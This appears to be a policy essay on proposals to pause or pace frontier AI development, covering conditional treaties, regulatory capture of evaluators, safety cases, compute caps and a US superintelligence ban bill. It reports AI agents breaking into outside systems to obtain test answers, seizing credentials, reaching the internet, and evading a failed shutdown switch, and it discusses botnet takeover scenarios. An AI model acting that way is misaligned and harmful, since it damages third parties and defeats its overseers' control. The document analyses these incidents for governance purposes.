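Pause advocates can point out how little changed. The two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI released a new model in November, even though a prime minister had publicly complained to the United Nations about an AI break-in. When OpenAI described the failures of its long-running model, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that "we have become numb to all this". He thought people now expected models to be misaligned and responded only when misalignment interfered with a planned release, although he praised OpenAI for pausing and publishing the details. If officials became equally used to such incidents, an institute that had to decide case by case what counted as unacceptable might never find a model unacceptable.

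Opponents of regulation can say that the harm was minor, that the companies dealt with it, and that a national halt in July would have cost far more than the break-in did. Anthropic found that its models in the cybersecurity tests had stuck to the exercises, hidden nothing and sometimes tried to stop. OpenAI cut its detection time from weeks to minutes between July and September. It also found that running a model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and controls could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

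This is a strong argument against a halt on the evidence of July, but a weaker one for leaving the matter to companies. The damage at Hugging Face stayed small partly because the agents were looking for test answers. They had obtained credentials for its databases and cloud services, which agents with a different goal could have used to do much more damage. The public also knows about the companies' corrections mostly from the companies, and the German wiki shows that OpenAI's disclosures could be incomplete.

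Proponents of a conditional treaty can argue that OpenAI had to improvise its response, and that stopping alone put it at a disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's view that a developer that holds back can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI has also said it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". A treaty with a clear trigger would be one such approach, and would also bind Anthropic and the Chinese developers.

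The events of May support them most. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet more than three weeks before the Medicare breach and six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If a rule had required OpenAI to report such a finding to an institute within days, someone outside the company could have asked questions while the problem was still confined to OpenAI's servers.

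## The September 2026 call to slow down, and the charge of regulatory capture

A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI development. In September the heads of several of those companies called for the slowdown itself. Critics answered that the industry wanted to write its own rules, and some called the plan a bid for regulatory capture, in which firms gain control of their own regulator. These critics were discussing a slowdown led by companies, but companies or governments could also capture the trigger body that a conditional treaty needs.

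### From an open letter to a plan

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28 and has 1,171 signatures. Its signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it.

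The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter therefore resembles the dormant period of a conditional treaty, when members prepare for a halt they may never need, but it has no trigger. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

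In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 and called for companies to start slowing down. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

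Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the case for a conditional treaty over an immediate pause is stronger, since a halt is more useful when researchers have dangerous behaviour to study. Pause advocates can reply that the same reasoning will always favour waiting for the next, more informative model.

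Amodei's plan has three parts. The first is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, including desks, badges and laptops. They would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The plan would not let the evaluators stop a training run, although Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block unsafe models, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

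*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the four levels of agreement Amodei had in mind, from the most feasible to the least. They include agreements between companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, made with the government's help because antitrust law might otherwise forbid them. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, whose cooperation Amodei expects to be hard to get.

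| What governments would agree | How it differs from a conditional treaty |
|---|---|
| Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Restricts uses of AI, not training |
| Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Could supply the tests for a trigger, but includes no duty to halt |
| Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Applies without waiting for a danger sign |
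| Substantially limit the overall rate of development, or pause | Could amount to a halt, but with no stated trigger |

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that a country gives up little advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post by Trent (2026), reports that Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, agreed as well. The post calls the slowdown a moat, or barrier against competitors.

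### Whether companies may agree to stop

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was his AI adviser until March, told the companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But he said they should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

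An agreement of that kind may be illegal without a waiver. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, written in June about an earlier Anthropic proposal, that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost such a case could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

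Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that is much like a conditional treaty between companies. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself, larger if each signs a contract with a shared auditor who can trigger a pause, and largest if the companies promise each other to stop. But the promises, checks and penalties that would make a pause credible are also the evidence a court would use to find an illegal agreement.

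The antitrust problem mostly disappears if a law requires the halt, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Sacks's complaint about a cartel is fair when applied to the coordination between companies that Amodei wants, but it does not apply to a treaty that members put into national law. Altman said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

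A legal arrangement can still protect established firms. In forty years, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new major long-distance airline. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses this example to support Sacks. Its columnist, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the column. Claude's authorship is a poor basis for the column's claims about motives, but the airline example is a good one. It shows that even a public body acting under a law can be captured.

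### What the critics wanted

Sacks had accused Anthropic of capture well before the essay. In October 2025, while complaining about state laws, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. By August 2026 he was objecting to a federal agency, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that it would lead to long queues for approval and give China an advantage. In September he wrote that if the companies still demanded a framework of their own, it would prove the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", according to The Patriot Post.

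His objection to an approval agency applies more readily to a conditional treaty than his objection to a cartel does, particularly if developers must prove that a model is safe before continuing. As a treaty member, China would have the same duty, so the treaty answers that part of his complaint if China complies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that even domestic rules would slow China somewhat, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

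Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. This helps newcomers, because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, whereas damages depend on what the product does. Liability can also discourage ordinary carelessness while a treaty is dormant, but it cannot replace the treaty's trigger. Amodei's botnet might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company as valuable as Anthropic could perhaps cover that, but a start-up worth $1 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it much less. And nobody could collect damages after a loss of control that killed everyone.

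Other critics thought the plan gave the public too little control. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the agreement between companies would let "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" set the standards and the speed limit for everyone, according to Huamani and Chan. A treaty would give other governments a formal say, but perhaps only a small one, because a Canadian company would still depend on decisions in Washington if only the American institute can look inside American models.

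Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, objects to the embedded evaluators in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He grants that Amodei is sincere but denies that the industry can police itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors, and that banks fear its fines. He thinks the evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

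Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that independent auditing remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" step until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to. She also wanted scientifically valid tests, without which regulation would have less force.

Sacks wants less regulation than Amodei does, while Karpf wants regulation that companies do not design. A conditional treaty that made access compulsory and its tests public would give Karpf and Tabassi much of what they ask for, but it would give Sacks more reason to complain about an approval agency.

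### How a company could capture the trigger body

To decide whether a company's new model meets the trigger, an institute needs the model, its training records and the logs of what it has done, all of which the company holds. Amodei admits that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). If the company can also withdraw access, the institute has a reason to avoid offending it. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

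The institute then needs people who can interpret the evidence, and the companies want to hire the same people. Karpf reports seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay about $400,000. An evaluator earning $80,000 would sit beside colleagues who earn five times as much, and Karpf expects such evaluators to apply for jobs at the company eventually. An evaluator who plans to apply soon may hesitate to stop the company's most valuable project, even if nobody offers a bribe.

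Companies can influence the rules as well as the decisions. An institute drafting a testing standard will ask the companies that have trained the largest models for advice, and they may recommend procedures they already follow. If the resulting audit cost $20 million, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion model but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. The large company might therefore gain an advantage over smaller competitors even if it honestly believes in the audit.

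A captured institute could therefore be too lax, as pause advocates fear, too strict towards newcomers, as opponents of regulation fear, or both. For example, reviewers who had worked at a leading company might accept its 200-page safety case because it followed a familiar method, but reject a start-up's 20-page case for a model that was no more dangerous.

The halt itself creates another incentive. Suppose the leading company is selling a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, its nearest rival has reached 10^26, and members forbid any training above 10^26. The leader can no longer improve its model, but nobody may match it until the halt ends. A leader might quietly welcome such a halt if it had just finished a model, but oppose it if it were about to finish one. Barten's 2024 treaty could have this effect because it would stop rivals too. Under the 2025 provisions, rivals could catch up, so the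 leader would have a strong reason to oppose the finding.

Amodei answers the charge of protecting incumbents by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules.

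Exemptions work well for audits and paperwork, but they cannot apply to the trigger, because a model that could escape human control is no safer when a small company with low revenue trains it. Members would also have to keep lowering the compute threshold, which would bring once-exempt companies under the treaty. Each revision would give the incumbents another chance to influence the threshold.

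The evidence that companies have already captured an evaluator is weak. Sacks says that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", but such ties are only a reason to check its work. METR has published findings that companies would not have welcomed, including gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and a calculation that Anthropic was very close to its own threshold for faster AI research. But METR has not had to decide whether a company must stop training, and a body with that power would face far more pressure.

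### When the government is the one in control

Barten chose public institutes partly because they are independent of companies, but they are not independent of governments. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included arranging voluntary tests with companies, assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by other governments.

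The British and American governments each changed their institute's remit without asking any other country. Neither change proves capture, since elected governments may set priorities for the bodies they fund. The British institute has also continued to study loss of control, and it helped to uncover OpenAI's misbehaving agents in 2026. But under a treaty, a member could change the remit of its part of the trigger body in the same way, and so weaken the trigger without formally withdrawing. The American remit would fit a treaty especially poorly, because a body with a duty to resist foreign regulation would have to help enforce an agreement under which foreign officials could call for American companies to stop.

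Governments can also be too strict, or strict for the wrong reasons. In mid-2026 the Trump administration restricted several advanced models "with few rules or transparency", as Nolan put it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The models may well have been dangerous, but a government that doesn't have to explain its decisions could use the same power to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. Kahn reports that, in response, Britain began to assess how losing access to American models would affect it. Treaty members would have similar doubts if the American institute found a foreign model too dangerous and then cleared a comparable American one.

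### Four safeguards

Proponents of a conditional treaty can offer several safeguards, the first of which is a public institute with legal powers. Such an institute can demand documents, enter a data centre and fine a company that refuses, and the company cannot cancel its contract. This deals with access and with Karpf's point about banks, but not with pay. Governments could raise salaries and bar evaluators for two years from joining a company they had examined, although some good candidates would then refuse the job. Public status also makes it easier for ministers to control an institute, a danger that members could reduce by writing each institute's remit and budget into the treaty.

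Published criteria would help against both kinds of capture. A captured institute can call almost any risk acceptable if the trigger is "unacceptable risk", and nobody can prove it wrong. But if the trigger is an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, the institute would have to deny an event that the victim can confirm. A start-up could also show that it had met the same standard as a larger rival. The institutes could publish the method and the pass mark, but would need to keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. Companies would then concentrate on influencing the criteria before publication, so smaller firms and other countries would need a say in the drafts.

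Licensed evaluators could add staff and skills that governments lack. The 2025 provisions already include accredited private auditors for security and risk management. But a licence doesn't make an auditor independent. Arthur Andersen was licensed, and Enron chose and paid it. Licensing matters less than having the institutes choose the evaluators, rotate them between companies and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that include embedded evaluators, which would at least make the arrangement less voluntary. The threat of losing a licence is also weak while very few groups can do the work. If regulators banned one of two qualified evaluators, the other would have to examine every company.

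The remaining safeguard is to have several institutes decide together. How much this helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose three institutes each have a 20% chance of clearing a dangerous model and a 20% chance of condemning a safe one, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all three make the same error is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^3, or 48.8%. The chance that two or more do is

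3 × 0.2^2 × 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4%.

| Votes needed for a halt | Chance that a dangerous model continues | Chance that a safe model is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A majority vote roughly halves both false alarms and missed dangers compared with a single institute. Pause advocates would prefer to let any one institute order a halt, but that might cause more false alarms than members would tolerate. The United States and China would probably each want a veto. If theirs were the only two institutes and both had to agree to a halt, a dangerous model would continue 36% of the time, which is more often than if either institute decided alone.

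The calculation also assumes that nobody can influence all three institutes at once. They would examine models from the same few companies, hire from the same small profession and perhaps use the same tests. If one misleading report from a developer deceived all three, the chance of missing the danger would be 20% under any voting rule. Secrecy makes this likely, because where only the home institute may see a model's inner workings, the other two must rely on that institute's summary when they vote. Joint teams with equal access would make the institutes' judgements more independent, but the American and Chinese governments would have to let each other's evaluators inside their most valuable companies.

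## The dispute over pacing AI by safety cases

Governments could try a conditional halt at home before they agree on one with each other. One popular proposal in late 2026 would do this with safety cases, which are arguments that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. The burden of proof would be on the company, which would have to convince outside auditors before deploying a model. If it failed, it would have to halt development until it had met their concerns.

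In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover opposes this rule because he thinks it would restrain companies too little and too late. He wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants a long international slowdown. He discusses US regulation, but most of his arguments also apply to a conditional treaty.

### Amodei's second essay

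On November 30, the day Westover's article appeared, Amodei published an outline of a federal law. He still thinks pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, because AI's benefits are so large and authoritarian states might build it first. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. But he wants the industry to slow down for what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

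Under his proposed law, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models too. The government could then block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". His September plan gave the evaluators no such power. The proposed law is a conditional halt, and its trigger is nearly the same as the one in the treaty provisions by Scholefield and colleagues and just as vague.

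Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project says he thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He supports the blocking power anyway, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. He disagrees more strongly with Amodei about how far one country can get alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is only months.

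Amodei also proposes a waiting period that would apply even without a finding of danger. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

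The law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and people could still sue a company that had complied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not enough, whereas Sacks would rely on liability instead of an approval agency.

### Braking near the cliff

Westover thinks it would be a mistake to slow AI only by blocking harmful deployments, even if auditors could always tell whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. A company can endanger people without deploying anything, because thieves could steal a model, or the research needed to make one, and use it without safeguards. Westover cites recent reports that outside security researchers had breached Anthropic's security. He concedes that poor security doesn't prove companies should pause now, since better models might help secure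 their systems.

Amodei's version largely avoids this criticism because it covers training as well as deployment and its risk assessments include security. The treaty provisions by Scholefield and colleagues do not avoid it, because they attach no consequence to a failed security audit. Members could correct this by letting the institutes stop a training run until the company could protect the finished model.

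Even a perfect warning might come too late. Westover compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. The driver may know exactly where the edge is and still go over because the brakes work less well than expected. In September, for example, the switch that should have stopped OpenAI's escaped agent failed.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver should stop because nobody knows where the edge is. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

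A treaty has both problems, which is another reason to set its trigger early and to rehearse a halt before anyone needs one.

Westover also objects to the rule's effect on people before any halt. Other countries have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous. Slowing down now would show that the company is serious, because it costs money. A halt with no set date might also take everyone by surprise and leave too little time for international talks.

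A treaty signed in advance avoids last-minute talks. It could also provide some evidence that members intend to comply, since a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centres before any danger sign appears.

The rule could also discourage openness. If a model misbehaves in public use or in a cybersecurity test, auditors have grounds to reject its safety case, so a company has a reason to avoid releasing or testing its models. It could keep its best models for its own research, and the public would then underestimate what AI can do. The same might happen under a treaty triggered by break-ins. Compulsory tests at fixed intervals, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, would help as long as they also covered models used only inside companies.

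### Approval without protection

Westover's other main objection starts from Miotti and Wasil's own admission that nobody knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, people would dispute their conclusions, and companies would press to continue. Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models under this pressure. Companies would then carry on as before with official approval, which would make racing look even more respectable than their own promises did.

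Read literally, the rule should have the opposite effect. An auditor who cannot tell whether a model is safe has not been persuaded that it is, so the company has to stop. Westover doubts that auditors would be so strict. He expects risk assessments to produce little positive evidence of danger even when the danger is high. If auditors then hesitated to stop a company without such evidence, the burden of proof would in practice return to the auditors.

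Companies would not have to win this argument often. Suppose auditors review 12 dangerous models in a year and have a 10% chance of giving in each time. The chance that they approve at least one is

1 − 0.9^12 = 72%.

A fixed limit needs only one political decision, although companies would lobby to loosen that as well.

Westover adds two smaller objections. Because a good safety case is hard to define, auditors or regulators could favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. They could also stop development for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and might let an adversary build powerful AI first. Opponents of regulation would probably make this second point their main objection.

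Westover can predict both errors without contradicting himself, because without a clear standard the outcome depends on how strict the auditors are.

There isn't much evidence yet about which error is more likely. OpenAI relied on a faulty safety case when it approved its September training run, but it was judging itself, and independent auditors might have questioned the assumptions.

### Slowing down without a finding of danger

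Westover would start with limits that don't depend on the auditors' judgment. The government could ban companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. It could also restrict the computing power they use for AI research, perhaps to zero. These limits would be stopgaps while governments tried to agree on an international ban.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the idea of restricting computing power. Companies would log every job on their chips, separate capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) from everything else, and publish totals verified by an independent auditor. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. Capping capabilities research at 15% would cut it by more than three-quarters,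 and the company could use the freed chips for customers or safety work.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several such measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model of AI progress to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
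|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
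| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | An intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement) | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period gains so little time because research continues during it. Gould and Bostock point out that a company can keep working with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly behind. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the newest model has a horizon of 100 hours, a company would be doing research with a model whose horizon is about 68 hours under a 60-day wait, or about 92 hours under a 14-day wait. The delay can still exceed the wait itself, because each generation arrives a little later and is then used to build the next. The 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, whereas Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain an extra year or two.

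These numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland's are medians of wide distributions. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. The 14-day estimates assume that companies keep up the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment.

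Larsen and Dean call their year a rough estimate and say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. Gould and Bostock's results are not an independent check on Lifland's, because both come from the same model. Someone who doesn't favour a long slowdown could usefully repeat the calculations with a different model.

The difference in what they restrict is a better reason than the exact numbers to think that a strict cap would slow progress more than a short wait. A wait only deprives researchers of their newest AI assistant, so it slows progress little if that assistant contributes little. A cap also limits experiments and training runs, which slows research by people as well as by AI.

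However, a cap on the share of computing power loosens as companies buy more chips. The company in the example could do as much capabilities research as before once its total computing power reached 4.3 times its original level. If the total doubled every year, that would take a little over two years. Westover suggests a cap of 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026, which would stay fixed as they grow.

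Auditors would still need judgement to apply a cap. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define, and they would count safety work as part of it if that work also makes models more capable. But misclassifying research does less harm than misjudging a safety case, which could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If auditors misclassify 1% of a company's computing power, capabilities research might take up 16% of the total when the limit is 15%.

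The verified records might be more useful to a treaty than the cap. Members can learn from chip counts how much computing power a country has, but not what its companies do with it. Records of each job would make a forbidden training run harder to hide, and would let a company that was slowing down prove it. Larsen and Dean think that if companies built the system now, governments could write rules faster later. They expect the year gained by the cap to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy.

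### Whether a company should stop first

A company could also stop without any law or treaty. In "Against SURA", the blogger Scott Alexander criticised people who think it must. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He describes it as the view that a company worried about alignment should stop regardless of what its rivals do, that its worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if China continues.

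In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) sets out Alexander's reasoning before disputing it. Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He believes much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on Plan C, which covers everything else, and he fears that telling the most careful companies to stop now would ruin it.

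As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies race to extend their lead, then agree to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this is functionally the same as a plan for America to dominate AI. He appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, which would not be the case if every company that trusted itself raced ahead.

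Plan C includes a conditional pause that nobody outside the companies would enforce. Westover's cliff analogy fits this plan better than it fits a treaty, because the companies intend to get close to the edge before they brake. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander said that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one.

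Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that companies are not always more willing to promise to stop under certain conditions than to stop outright. The conditional promise seems like a smaller commitment, but he points out that it requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence, including evidence about how its rivals will behave. Companies tend not to act on such evidence.

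Suppose three companies each promise to stop once they are 75% sure that the other two will. Each company thinks each rival has an 80% chance of keeping its word. If those chances are independent, the chance that both rivals will stop is 0.8^2, or 64%, so all three companies continue even though each would have preferred a joint stop. If inspectors could raise that 80% to 95%, the chance that both rivals will stop would be about 90%, and all three companies would stop.

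Irving would have a company stop frontier training at once, on terms that suited its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if others did not follow. He thinks Alexander attacked a weaker plan with no such provisions. A company following Irving's plan would still have to judge what its rivals were doing, but it would do so while paused, whereas Anthropic's old policy let the company keep training while it reconsidered its thresholds.

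Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen, but thinks that reasonable calls to stop could help both plans.

A treaty would remove some of the ambiguity that worries Irving, because a trigger body would announce its finding to every member at once. But an American government that doubted whether China had stopped would still be in much the same position as the three companies. For disputed findings, members could follow Irving's order, halting when one institute reported the sign and resuming after 30 days unless the others confirmed it. A false alarm would then lead to a 30-day halt, which members might tolerate more easily than one with no end date.

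### What politicians might adopt

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects governments to try to pace AI in the near future, once its speed or further incidents frighten people. He worries that nobody has settled what pacing means. Opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters claim benefits that would not appear. He thinks that unless somebody works out the mechanisms soon, policymakers will adopt a flawed one. A politician could easily vote for Amodei's waiting period believing it would gain a year or two.

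Leicht considers a pause a blunder, because whoever stopped would later have to resume from a worse position. Pacing would let a government speed up when it was comfortable with security and slow down when its institutions could not cope. He similarly argued in an interview for ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis* that a pause would not work but a coordinated slowdown might.

In *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a critic summarises Leicht's earlier case against a pause. Leicht thinks AI is going better than one could have expected because power is spread among several parties, liberal democracies control the supply chain, and there is little compute overhang (unused computing power that could let AI advance suddenly). The critic thinks Leicht treats a pause as exchanging this situation for a random one. Leicht also expects a pause to appeal only to the more radical wings of both American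 political parties.

His argument is much stronger against an immediate pause than against a conditional treaty, which would require a halt only after evaluators had found that things were going badly. By then, the exchange might be worth making. But compute overhang would be a problem for any long halt. If factories kept producing AI chips for two years while nobody could use them for frontier training, developers could begin far larger training runs the day the halt ended. To prevent that, members would have to limit chip production or raise the permitted size of training runs gradually.

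### What safety cases could do in a treaty

Unlike caps and waiting periods, safety cases can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, at least when the model is weak enough to test properly. A 15% cap slows careful and careless companies equally, and would keep slowing them even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. It also doesn't reward a company for being safer than its rivals. Under a rule based on safety cases, a company that finds better evidence of safety is allowed to continue, so it has a reason to pay for the research.

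Westover accepts that risk assessment should influence the pace of AI, and he wants an international ban to last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Someone would have to decide when that science was good enough, and a developer that wanted to restart would have to present something very like a safety case. He objects mainly to relying on safety cases before they work. That is a good reason not to make them a treaty's only protection, but members would probably still need them to lift a halt.

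A waiting period could help the auditors by giving them 60 to 90 days to examine a new model before the company used it to build the next one. Lifland prefers caps to pacing by safety cases, but he supports compulsory tests and a longer waiting period.

Treaty members could also combine the measures. While the treaty was dormant, they could require verified computing records and a waiting period, neither of which needs a finding of danger. A rejected safety case could then trigger the halt. Opponents of regulation would point out that such a treaty restricts AI from its first day, but the early restrictions would be far lighter than those in MIRI's draft.

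National law may be the easier place to begin. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, but more pessimistic about international restraint. Lifland and colleagues suggested starting with domestic rules and then extending them abroad, and thought most of their proposals could work in both settings. Safety-case requirements would be among the hardest to extend, because neither the American nor the Chinese government would want the other's auditors to read its companies' secrets.

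## The US bill to ban superintelligence, and the fear of a permanent ban

Opponents of regulation see a conditional treaty as a delayed ban, partly because a company that must halt until it can write a convincing safety case could be halted for decades. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on September 23, 2026, helps test whether this fear is justified.

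The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and immediately pause the most advanced AI development, so unlike a conditional treaty, it has no dormant period. It is still relevant to conditional treaties because it lists the "precursor" traits that its sponsors regard as signs of danger. Governments negotiating a treaty would need a similar list and might copy this one.

### What the bill would outlaw

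The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The European Union uses the same threshold, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

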